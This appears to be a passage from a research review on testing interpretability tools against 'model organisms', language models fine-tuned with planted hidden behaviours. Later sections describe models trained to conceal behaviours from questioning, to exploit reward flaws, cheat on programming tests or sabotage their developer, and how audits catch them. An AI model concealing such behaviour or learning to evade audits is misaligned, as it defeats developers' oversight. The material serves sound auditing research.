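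In a third task, explainers described what activates a given SAE feature. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen scored 70. The reference answers were Neuronpedia's labels. A human reviewed a sample of 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed only about 27 of the zeros to the explainer's mistakes. Poor labels were the most common cause of the rest.

### The objection from a shared representation space

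*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the advantage of self-explanation follows from the architecture. A copy of the target already works with the same kinds of activations, while a different model must first learn to translate them. The copy should therefore do better even without any special ability to examine itself.

Similarity between the two models seems to matter more than whether a model is explaining itself, as Belinda Li and colleagues also suggest. In their experiments, Llama 3 8B, an earlier model whose activations closely resemble those of Llama 3.1 8B, described the newer model's features just as well as the newer model did. On Gemma 2 9B's features, however, the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 57% and the original only 43%. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6 at describing Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary activations, but 33.8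 after the researchers trained a layer to convert those activations into the larger model's format.

The objection fits input ablation less well, because the explainer receives only text and has nothing to translate. A better explanation in that case is that a model can predict its own answer by working it out. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but they don't count it as introspection, which they think requires the model to represent its own internal states. This distinction matters more for claims about self-awareness than for someone who wants accurate predictions about a model and can use a copy of it to get them.

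Singh and colleagues also show that passing a test may not require access to the model, even when the correct answers are calculated from the model. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, language models had to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of the input words alone, and these matched or beat the language models. When they changed the experiment to break the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

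### Newer verbalizers and the text-only baseline

Not all verbalizer papers from 2026 include a text-only comparison. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation of its last token. A second model answers questions from the reconstruction, and a judge compares its answers with the original text. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61 overall, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier verbalizer. The main table includes only verbalizers, with no row for a model that reads the original text. That model's score would be a ceiling here, because the goal is to recover the text. The scores measure how much of the text an activation preserves, not what the target model has inferred from it.

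*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different control. It applies one verbalizer to three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word, while all three process the same text. The verbalizer had not been exposed to these versions before, and it gave a different answer for each. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's memory can explain the differences, so they must come from the activations.

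Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the verbalizer together with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the verbalizer's description. This scores the description against the activation instead of the text. However, a description that only repeated the input might also score well, since the input produced the activation. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder whose training began with implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as autoencoders that began with plausible ones, even though 99.3% of its own statements were implausible.

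## Language models with trained-in behaviours

A verbalizer's reports about a language model are hard to check because nobody knows everything the model has inferred from a text. One solution is to train the model to show an unusual behaviour, then test whether an explainer can discover it without a hint. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism.

The answer key is a short description of the intended behaviour, such as "recommends Italian food when people ask what to eat". It describes what the experimenters put into the training data. They can also check it against the trained model by counting how often the model behaves that way, which isn't possible with an object outline. But the count doesn't show how the network produces the behaviour.

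### Conversations, documents and preferences

Experimenters usually take a finished chat model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They use three main kinds of data:

- Example conversations show the behaviour, and the model learns to imitate the replies. This is transcript distillation.
- Synthetic documents describe the behaviour or take it for granted. For instance, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown the behaviour, then trained the model on them.
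- Preference pairs contain two replies to the same prompt, only one of which shows the behaviour.

The usual method for preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b))])

Here a is the preferred reply and b is the rejected one, p is a reply's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from b to a. If the replies differ only in that a suggests risotto and b suggests curry, the model can learn little from the pair except to favour risotto over curry.

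Models with the same behaviour may work differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention submarines whenever they discuss military matters. The original model mentioned them in about 21% of its answers to military questions, and most of the trained ones did so in about 75%. A trained model might recognise a military topic and then add a submarine, or it might have become more likely to mention submarines on every topic. Multiplying the odds of a mention by 12 would raise a rate of 21% to 76%, but a rate of 0.02% on other topics would rise only to 0.24%. The trained models in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 0% to 0.4% of answers on other topics, so their outputs fit either account, and an explainer that answers "submarines" gets credit in both cases.

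*Pando* acknowledges a similar gap. Each of its 720 models learned to follow a known decision-tree rule, but the paper doesn't claim that the networks store the rules as trees.

### Traces of the training data

A model organism's activations can reveal what it was trained on even when it is processing unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over all the texts. They then used Patchscopes to turn this average difference, δ, into a list of words. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it wrote.

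One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its word list included "culinary". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

Minder and colleagues gave this information to a language model agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested the agent on 33 model organisms and graded its answers from 1 to 5. For most of the models, an answer needed only the general topic or a similarly rough idea to get a 2, but it needed details to get a higher grade.

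| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activations | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that δ reflects overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original activation:

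h̃ = P · h_original + (I − P) · h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

For example, if δ points along the first axis and the two activations are (1, 2) and (4, 3), the result is (1, 3). This replacement made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them, as expected if δ were a bias towards the training topic. In the third, the effect on web text was no larger than that of replacing other directions.

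An explainer can therefore succeed on these models by reading traces of the training set. Unlike an edge detector, it does look inside the model, but it may mainly recover the topic of the fine-tuning data. Knowing the topic would be much less useful for a model whose bad behaviour came from broad training. When Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, they found few or no traces.

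Cloud and Slocum (2025) describe the same problem in *Narrow finetuning is different*. Slocum wanted to use models with false beliefs to test auditing methods, but the beliefs were so prominent in the activations that the tests were too easy. They also partly defend testing on such models. Some customers of AI companies fine-tune models on narrow data, and if a model were scheming against its developers, its schemes might also show in its activations at irrelevant moments.

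Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the traces. With 40,000 synthetic documents, adding only 4,000 web texts reduced them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But mixing can also weaken the behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the level of an ordinary model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. An explainer's score may then fall because there is less behaviour to find.

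### Three behaviours, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training method from the strength of the behaviour. Besides the submarine models, they trained some models to favour Italian food and others to treat as true eight false claims about cakes, such as that butter should come straight from the freezer.

Each behaviour was trained in by seven methods. Six of them fine-tune a finished model, using transcript distillation, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is more realistic. It repeats the preference training that the developers of the open model OLMo 2 1B used, but changes or adds some pairs so that they show the behaviour. These make up less than 2.5% of the roughly 380,000 pairs. For comparison, one of the submarine models made by ordinary DPO was fine-tuned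 on only 368 pairs.

They did all this with both OLMo and Gemma 3 1B, which gave 42 models. Repeat runs with the data in a different order and extra submarine models trained on newly generated data brought the total to 61.

They also made 96 students by distillation. A teacher model with the behaviour answers prompts on the relevant topic, and a student based on the other architecture learns to imitate the answers. Most teachers had been trained with one of the seven methods. The rest were ordinary models instructed to show the behaviour.

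Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training to match the strength of the behaviour across models. They measured strength as the share of answers to 435 relevant prompts that showed the behaviour. They report that every trained model came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version, except the OLMo cake models trained on documents, which reached 24.4% and 23.4% compared with 30.6%. Their detailed results contain a few more exceptions, such as a repeat run in which a cake model reached 24.1% and the integrated version reached 33.6%.

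A six-point match is also loose when the behaviour is rare. The OLMo models trained to prefer Italian food showed the preference in 9.2% to 14.5% of answers, against 3.0% for the original model. Some of the differences between explainers' scores on these models could still come from how strongly the models had learned the preference.

### How much the scores varied

The main comparison covers four explainers, all applied to the difference between a trained model's activations and those of an earlier version:

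- Activation oracles describe the difference in words.
- Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes.
- The logit lens converts the difference directly into probabilities for words, using the matrix that normally produces the model's output.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but first corrects for changes in how the layers represent information.

For oracles and steering, a language model that doesn't know the behaviour reads the results and guesses the behaviour. A judge then compares the guess with the answer key. For the two lenses, a judge who already knows the behaviour picks out the relevant words among the 100 most likely and adds up their probabilities. The lens test is easier because nobody has to work out the behaviour from the words.

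The logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models show how large the differences can be:

| Training method | Military answers with submarines | Lens score, last layer | Lens score, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

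In the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the lowest-scoring model mentions submarines most often. The model that scores highest in the last layer scores lowest one layer earlier. A benchmark built from one of these models could make the logit lens look excellent or nearly useless.

The ranking of the training methods also changed with the behaviour, the explainer and sometimes the base model. Integrated DPO ranked most consistently, with the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. Its logit lens score for Italian food was an exception.

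Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gaps between methods. However, Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the OLMo cake models, which were mostly hard to interpret. Generating new training data for the submarine models had a larger effect, generally lowering their scores.

Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make the behaviour harder to find. Across eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to conflict with the results of Minder and colleagues, but they didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant.

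Distillation made a much larger difference. These are the average accuracies of guesses based on the oracles' descriptions:

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of ordinary DPO models | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

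Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, while a student is trained only on its teacher's normal writing. Another possible reason is that the behaviour is less common in the student's data. If a teacher recommends Italian food in 12% of its answers, most of the student's training examples won't include that recommendation. In either case, the oracles' success seems to depend heavily on the style and content of the training set.

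Students of the instructed models were often easier to interpret. But some of them showed the behaviour on unrelated topics or revealed it in ordinary outputs, so their scores are hard to compare with the rest.

Both oracles and the logit lens generally did worse without an earlier version of the model for comparison, and without it the oracles' scores for Italian food hardly varied between training methods. An auditor may not have a suitable earlier version of a commercial model.

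### What ordinary outputs give away

A trained-in behaviour can sometimes be discovered without a model's activations because it shows in the model's answers, as when a bedtime story mentions submarines. Szablewski and colleagues therefore ran a check that uses only the model's ordinary answers to 20 unrelated requests, such as writing a poem about rain or suggesting hobbies. A language model reads the answers and guesses the behaviour, and a judge grades the guess from 1 to 5. The check shows how well someone could score without looking inside the model, though it is not strictly a model-free baseline because the answers come from the trained model.

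Most models' ordinary answers revealed almost nothing about their trained-in behaviours. The exceptions were the two OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, whose answers often contained enough clues to identify the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues excluded these two models from the main results, along with the two corresponding Gemma models and the eight students of these four models. They excluded one more student because its writing was incoherent.

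The check makes the comparison between explainers fairer, but it doesn't show that an auditor needs to look inside the models that passed, because the requests deliberately avoid the topics that trigger the behaviour. If a model was trained to mention submarines when asked about wars, for example, someone could soon discover this by asking it a few questions about wars.

Methods that don't use a model's internals can be strong competitors to those that do. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding differences in behaviour between two models. An improved method based on a language model's descriptions did about as well as one based on SAEs.

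*Pando* compares tools that examine a model's internals with the simplest alternative, asking the model to explain itself. When the developers trained models to state their rule truthfully, agents that relied on these explanations predicted new decisions at least as well as agents with any of the tools. When models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing didn't reliably help.

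### Damage from the training

Training a behaviour into a model can also damage the rest of it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that of two cake models that showed the behaviour equally often, one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. When they retested 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

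This correlation comes from 19 models and three behaviours, so it can't show that the damage caused the lower scores. Wang and colleagues also trained models to give biased medical answers, and the relationship in those models depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

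They advise against adding general chat data by default, because it changed their medical models' written reasoning. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the models' reasoning texts used bullet points, versus 1.5% for the original model. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible to remove readable traces, but the medical models had hardly any to remove.

Wang and colleagues prefer to average the weights of the original and trained models:

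W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

One model with an age bias showed the bias as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. Lowering q further, towards the original model, restored more medical accuracy, but at q = 0.6 and below the bias became too weak for the study.

### Auditing as a test of its own

The best argument for model organisms is that they directly test whether auditors can do what they need to do, which is find hidden behaviours. Compiled transformers have known mechanisms but are tiny. Among large language models, only model organisms have a hidden behaviour that someone knows in advance.

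In an auditing game, experimenters train a behaviour into a model, and teams that don't know what it is try to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 game, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Such games are expensive, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the human teams with a language model agent, which can repeat the search many times.

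The benchmark has 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with conversations and with synthetic documents. When someone asked the models about hidden behaviours, their answers often revealed them, so the researchers trained the models further not to confess. One version of this training used only examples of not confessing, and the other, called KTO, also used examples of confessing to discourage it. The 14 behaviours, two kinds of training data and two kinds of further training give 56 models.

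The agent talks to a model, uses any tools it has and then makes ten guesses about the model's trained-in behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess matches. Flattery, self-promotion and deference to users are obvious guesses, so the success rate of an agent that had never talked to the model would be a useful baseline.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has the model continue the beginnings of many different texts without the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that use activations helped somewhat on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessions, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO models, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

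Traces of the training data may contribute here too, even though the best tool doesn't use activations. That tool worked best on models trained on documents, which had learned to write this sort of text. Another tool makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model that praised only Anthropic's researchers wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour.

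Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on those trained with the hardest. A score on *AuditBench* is therefore evidence that a tool helps this agent find a hidden behaviour in models trained in a particular way. The score also depends on how well the agent uses the tool. On models trained to cheat on programming tests, SAEs revealed features related to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

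Some evidence suggests that skill at finding planted behaviours carries over to models without them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that Anthropic's auditing agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic also used the agent on Claude 4, where it found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. The agent works by holding hundreds of conversations, so this is stronger evidence for auditing by conversation than for explainers that read activations.

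Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. The harmless models matter because an auditor who suspected every model would also have caught the saboteurs. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result does not show whether the same audit would catch a model that was hiding it.
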